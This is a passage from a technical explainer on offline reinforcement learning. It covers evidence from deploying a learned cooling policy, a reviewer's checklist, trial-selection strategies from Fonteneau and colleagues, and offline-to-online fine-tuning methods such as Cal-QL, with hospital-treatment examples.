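The measured savings cover only the air-cooling units. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which may raise energy use in the plant that chills the water. Most of the fans' saving comes from running them more slowly, since their power rises with the cube of their speed and a 7% reduction in speed saves about 20%. The highest figure, 21%, comes from comparing a day in November with conventional control in May. Comparisons within the same week in May gave 14 to 18%. Global Data Solutions, which supported the experiments, also helped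 to fund the study and employs four of its authors.

The safety record is good but short. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, then after 2,000 hours without one, the true rate could still be as high as one every 670 hours, or about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one a year would take about three years without a violation. The conventional controller also stayed below the limit in a 14-day comparison, so the record doesn't show that the new policy is safer.

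Even so, this is more real-world evidence than most methods have. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that algorithms for learned cooling have advanced faster than the evidence from deploying them.

### What a reviewer should ask for

Someone who has to approve a policy computed from records can ask for most of the following before it controls anything:

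1. A list of every trial, in the real system or a simulator, that influenced a setting. Zhan and colleagues, for example, tuned the weight on estimated value between 2.5 and 10, and a reviewer would want to know how many of those versions ran on real equipment.
2. Estimated returns for the current policy and for a good imitation of it, from records that played no part in training or tuning. If the new policy barely beats the imitation, there is little reason to accept the extra risk.
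3. The states where the new policy departs from current practice, with the number of original records behind each departure and the effective sample size of the evaluation. Experts should read individual cases, starting with the thinnest data.
4. A calculation of how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be to cancel the improvement. In the drug example, a 58 to 42 split was enough. Doctors or operators can judge whether an influence of that size is plausible.
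5. Results from a hospital, site or year that the analyst left out entirely.
6. A silent run on live data, in which the policy makes recommendations and people ignore them. This can expose late measurements, missing inputs and absurd doses, though it can't show what would happen if anyone followed the advice.
7. A plan for a gradual start, with hard limits that the learned policy cannot override, a tested way back to the old controller, and a stopping rule written in advance. The plan should state what failure rate the trial is long enough to detect.

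## Deciding which new data to collect

A gradual start produces records that the original file lacked, including the results of deliberately chosen actions. When only a few such trials are possible, which ones are chosen can matter more than how many there are. In *Optimal Sample Selection for Batch-Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Rachelson, Schnitzler and colleagues (2011) searched for small sets of transitions from which fitted Q iteration computes good policies. In a test problem where a car has to climb a hill, fewer than 20 transitions were enough for an optimal policy. According to Fonteneau, however, finding them took hundreds of thousands of samples, whereas an analyst has to choose the trials before seeing any results.

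### Trials that narrow the bounds

Fonteneau and colleagues proposed two strategies for deterministic systems, which *Sampling strategies for batch mode reinforcement learning* (2013) presents together. One of them uses the bounds behind CGRL. Each sequence of actions has an upper bound on its return as well as a lower one. If its upper bound is below another sequence's lower bound, it can't be optimal and the analyst can discard it. In the earlier example with four records, the bounds are:

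| Sequence | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| AB | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| BA | −1.9 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| BB | 1.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

We can rule out AA because AB guarantees 2.8. The other three remain candidates. The gaps for BA and BB are wide because nobody has tried B near state 0.

The strategy then considers every trial (x, u) that the analyst could run. For each one it goes through all the results (r, y) that the existing records and the Lipschitz constants allow, recomputes the bounds, discards the sequences that can no longer be optimal, and notes the widest gap left. It selects the trial for which this gap is smallest in the worst case:

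$$\min_{(x,u)}\;\max_{(r,y)\ \text{compatible}}\;\max_{\pi\ \text{still a candidate}}\;\big[U_\pi-L_\pi\big],$$

where U and L are the upper and lower bounds for a sequence π.

In the example, the selected trial is B in state 0, after which no gap can exceed 7.8. Suppose the trial gives a reward of 2 and leads to state 2. The file already has a record of B from state 2, so the return of BB is now known to be exactly 5.0. The upper bounds for AB and BA fall to 4.2 and 3.9, so this single trial proves that BB is optimal, whereas the cautious planner had chosen AB.

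Fonteneau and colleagues tested the strategy on a system in which both the next state and the reward equal x + u. With five actions (−0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2) and three steps, there are 125 action sequences, and only one is optimal. They started with one record of each action, added chosen trials one at a time, and averaged the number of remaining candidate sequences over 50 runs. About 40 chosen samples separated good sequences from bad ones as well as 80 samples drawn uniformly.

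Halving the number of trials would be valuable in a hospital, but the comparison overstates the strategy's advantage. Fonteneau and colleagues say that trying all the sequences would take 155 trials, but many sequences pass through the same states. Only nine different states can occur before the last action, so 45 trials would cover every action in each state and answer the question with certainty.

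The strategy also requires a lot of computation, so Fonteneau and colleagues used random search over both trials and results. Random search may miss the worst result and so select a less useful trial. The bounds remain correct because the analyst computes them from real records after each trial.

They conjecture that the strategy eliminates every suboptimal sequence after finitely many trials. If the best suboptimal sequence falls short of the optimum by ε, only optimal sequences can remain once every candidate's gap is below ε/2. However, they do not prove that the chosen trials always shrink the gaps that far.

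The bounds can also help decide when to stop collecting data. Fonteneau suggests comparing the cautious plan, which has the highest lower bound, with the optimistic plan, which has the highest upper bound. If they are the same plan, more exploration may be unnecessary. That plan may still not be the best, because a plan with bounds of 3 and 10 can be worse than one with bounds of 2 and 9. A safer rule is to stop when the gap between the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound is too small to justify another trial.

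### Trials that could overturn the plan

The other strategy needs no Lipschitz constants. It looks for trials that would change the current plan, and Fonteneau describes it as a search for experiments that falsify the computed policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute a plan from the current file.
2. Draw a state and an action at random, and predict the reward and the next state with a model.
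3. Add the predicted transition to the file and compute the plan again.
4. If the plan changes, run that trial on the real system. Otherwise draw another state and action, and after a set number of failed attempts run a random trial.

Fonteneau tested this on the car problem. Reaching the top gives a reward of 1 for each remaining step, while leaving the track on the wrong side or going too fast gives −1 per step. The planner and the model both used the nearest record with the same action. After 1,000 transitions, 28% of the 50 runs produced a plan with a return of 2, the highest in any run. With uniformly drawn transitions, no plan had a positive return, and 62% had a negative one. Uniform sampling took about 10,000 transitions to match the results from the chosen samples.

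With a nearest-record model, the predicted transition is a copy of the closest existing record, placed at a new point. This copy can change the plan only if it becomes the closest record to states that were previously closest to a record other than the original. The strategy therefore finds places where the plan depends on which of two neighbouring records a state is matched to. The model cannot predict a result unlike any already recorded. If the puddle records are deleted from the puddle world data, a predicted trial in the gap would show an ordinary reward and might well leave the plan unchanged, so the strategy might not test the one place where the plan was wrong.

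Both strategies assume that the analyst can put the system into any chosen state. An engineer can often do this with a machine on a test bench, but a doctor has to wait for a patient in that state.

Neither strategy would detect hidden confounding. In the earlier example of a drug that only appeared to raise mortality, the file had plenty of records of both choices, so there was no gap to fill.

### Why performance can fall at first contact

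Researchers who work with neural networks usually let the offline policy collect the new data itself and keep training it on the results. They call this offline-to-online reinforcement learning, and the online part fine-tuning. A policy trained with cautious methods often gets worse before it improves.

In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to the low values that conservative Q-learning (CQL) assigns. Suppose a policy's usual treatment has a true return of 60, but CQL's penalty has pushed its estimate down to 20. During fine-tuning, the policy tries another treatment with a true return of 35. The new records raise that treatment's estimate to about 35, so the policy switches to it even though it is worse. The policy returns to the better treatment only after enough new data have corrected the old estimate. In a simulated task where a robot picks up an object,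 Nakamoto and colleagues found that performance recovered as CQL's values rose to a realistic level.

Their remedy is to make the values calibrated, which means that the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is at least the true value of some reference policy. They use the behaviour policy as the reference, because the rewards that followed each recorded state give a direct estimate of its value V^b(x). Cal-QL changes one term of the CQL penalty:

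$$\mathbb E_{x,\,u\sim h}\big[\max\big(Q(x,u),\,V^b(x)\big)\big]-\mathbb E_{(x,u)\sim\text{data}}\big[Q(x,u)\big].$$

Cal-QL replaces Q(x, u) in CQL's penalty with the maximum of Q(x, u) and V^b. Once an estimate is below V^b, lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty, so training stops pushing it down. If the doctors' own return in the example is 50, the estimate for the usual treatment stays at 50 or above, and the treatment worth 35 no longer looks better. The policy could still switch to one worth 55, so calibration limits the loss but doesn't rule it out.

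Nakamoto and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total shortfall from the best policy during fine-tuning. For K rounds, with Q̂ₖ and hₖ the estimate and the policy in round k, they split it into two parts:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*-\max_u \hat Q_k\big]+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\max_u\hat Q_k-V^{h_k}\big].$$

Overestimates make the second sum large, which pessimism controls. The first sum is large when estimates are too low, but this matters only once the policy starts to learn from new trials.

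These are averages over 11 simulated robot tasks, with scores out of 100 and regret scaled so that 1 is the worst:

| Method | Score before | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| CQL, then no penalty online | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

Dropping the penalty at the start of fine-tuning did more harm than keeping it. CQL and Cal-QL did about equally well on a diverse dataset. On a narrow dataset, in which a scripted controller had always walked a robot from the same start to the same goal, CQL's values were far too low, and its performance fell and never recovered. Cal-QL had no such fall. Hospital records are more like the narrow dataset, so a hospital should expect the larger drop.

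### What to keep from the offline phase

Later results give less support to any single remedy. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) used offline training as a phase within online learning. Cal-QL ended with lower performance than the IQL-based variants in every environment. But on the hopping robot, IQL's performance dropped drastically when fine-tuning began, and it took up to a million steps to recover and improve on its starting level.

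Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for such contradictions. An agent starts fine-tuning with a policy and a dataset from the offline phase, and they argue that fine-tuning should preserve whichever has the higher return. To preserve the dataset, one can mix old records into every training batch, often in equal numbers with new ones. To preserve the policy, one can let it collect data for a while before changing it, or keep the offline penalty. Their rule predicted the better approach in 45 of 63 settings and favoured the worse approach in three. It was right in 24 of the 32 settings where the policy was clearly better and 19 of the 23 where the dataset was, but in only two of the eight where they were about equal.

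An analyst can read the dataset's average return directly from the data. The policy's return is harder to get because it requires either trials or off-policy evaluation, which has its own weaknesses. A short pilot with the policy held fixed would measure that return and supply the first new records. *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar preliminary phase, which trains a second value function on old and new data before fine-tuning so that the new function does not disrupt the policy when fine-tuning begins.

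Sometimes the old records are no longer available, for example because a hospital cannot share them. *ANCHOR* (2026) shows with CQL on four tasks that removing the old records can cause an early drop in performance, while keeping CQL's penalty throughout can lower the final success rate. It measures that drop over the first 100,000 steps. In the HIV study, where each patient contributed 200 steps over 1,000 days, collecting that many steps would take 500 patients.

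Imitation can also fail without the old data. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found that a network that keeps imitating its data during fine-tuning ends up imitating the agent's own narrow, recent experience. It soon loses the behaviour it learned offline, the agent's actions become less varied, and the new data becomes less useful for estimating values. Freezing the imitation network at the start of fine-tuning substantially improved results for three algorithms across seven groups of tasks.

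### Informative trials and safe trials

The most informative trials are often the ones a cautious policy avoids. In the four-record example, taking B in state 0 was the most informative trial because so little was known about it. It could have led to state 5, where taking A next might give a reward as low as −2.9. The bound-based strategy measures the worst case only by the widest remaining gap, so it ignores harm during the trial.

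*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured both sides of this conflict in simulation. Its method trains a pool of policies, from one that maximises predicted return to one that minimises model uncertainty. When the online task matched the offline data, the most pessimistic policy did best. When the dynamics and rewards had changed, the most optimistic one did. The method therefore keeps several policies and lets a bandit algorithm choose among them in each state. The bandit adds a bonus for uncertainty,

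$$\omega\sqrt{x^\top A^{-1}x},$$

where A summarises the states in which it has already used a policy. This has the same form as the penalty that Jin and colleagues subtract in their pessimistic algorithm. The difference in sign is reasonable in a simulator, where a bad trial costs only time.

In a hospital, the analyst can set a limit on the expected harm from a trial and use the existing data to calculate how many patients the trial can include. In the earlier two-drug example, the robust plan gives every patient drug A as long as drug B has only ten records, so the hospital never collects the records that could show B to be better. Suppose the hospital accepts an expected loss of at most five recoveries. In the worst case, 77% of patients recover with A and only 33% with B, so the hospital can give B to 11 patients.

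If 80% of them recover, the lower limit for B rises and a few more patients may have it. But this allowance runs out after 20 patients, and the robust plan needs about 63 more records of B before it switches. With a limit of ten recoveries, the trial could continue until the switch. A limit that is too strict can thus cost some patients a recovery and still leave the question open. (The calculation ignores the wider margins needed when someone checks the results repeatedly.)

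In this example, caution decreases automatically, and only for the drug that patients received. SPIBB's counting rule does the same in steps. With CQL, the analyst has to lower α by hand, and lowering a single α for the whole policy reduces caution about untested treatments as well as tested ones. New records justify less caution only for the cases they cover, and only while the system stays the same. If the patients or the equipment change, the old counts overstate how much is known, and the margins should widen again.
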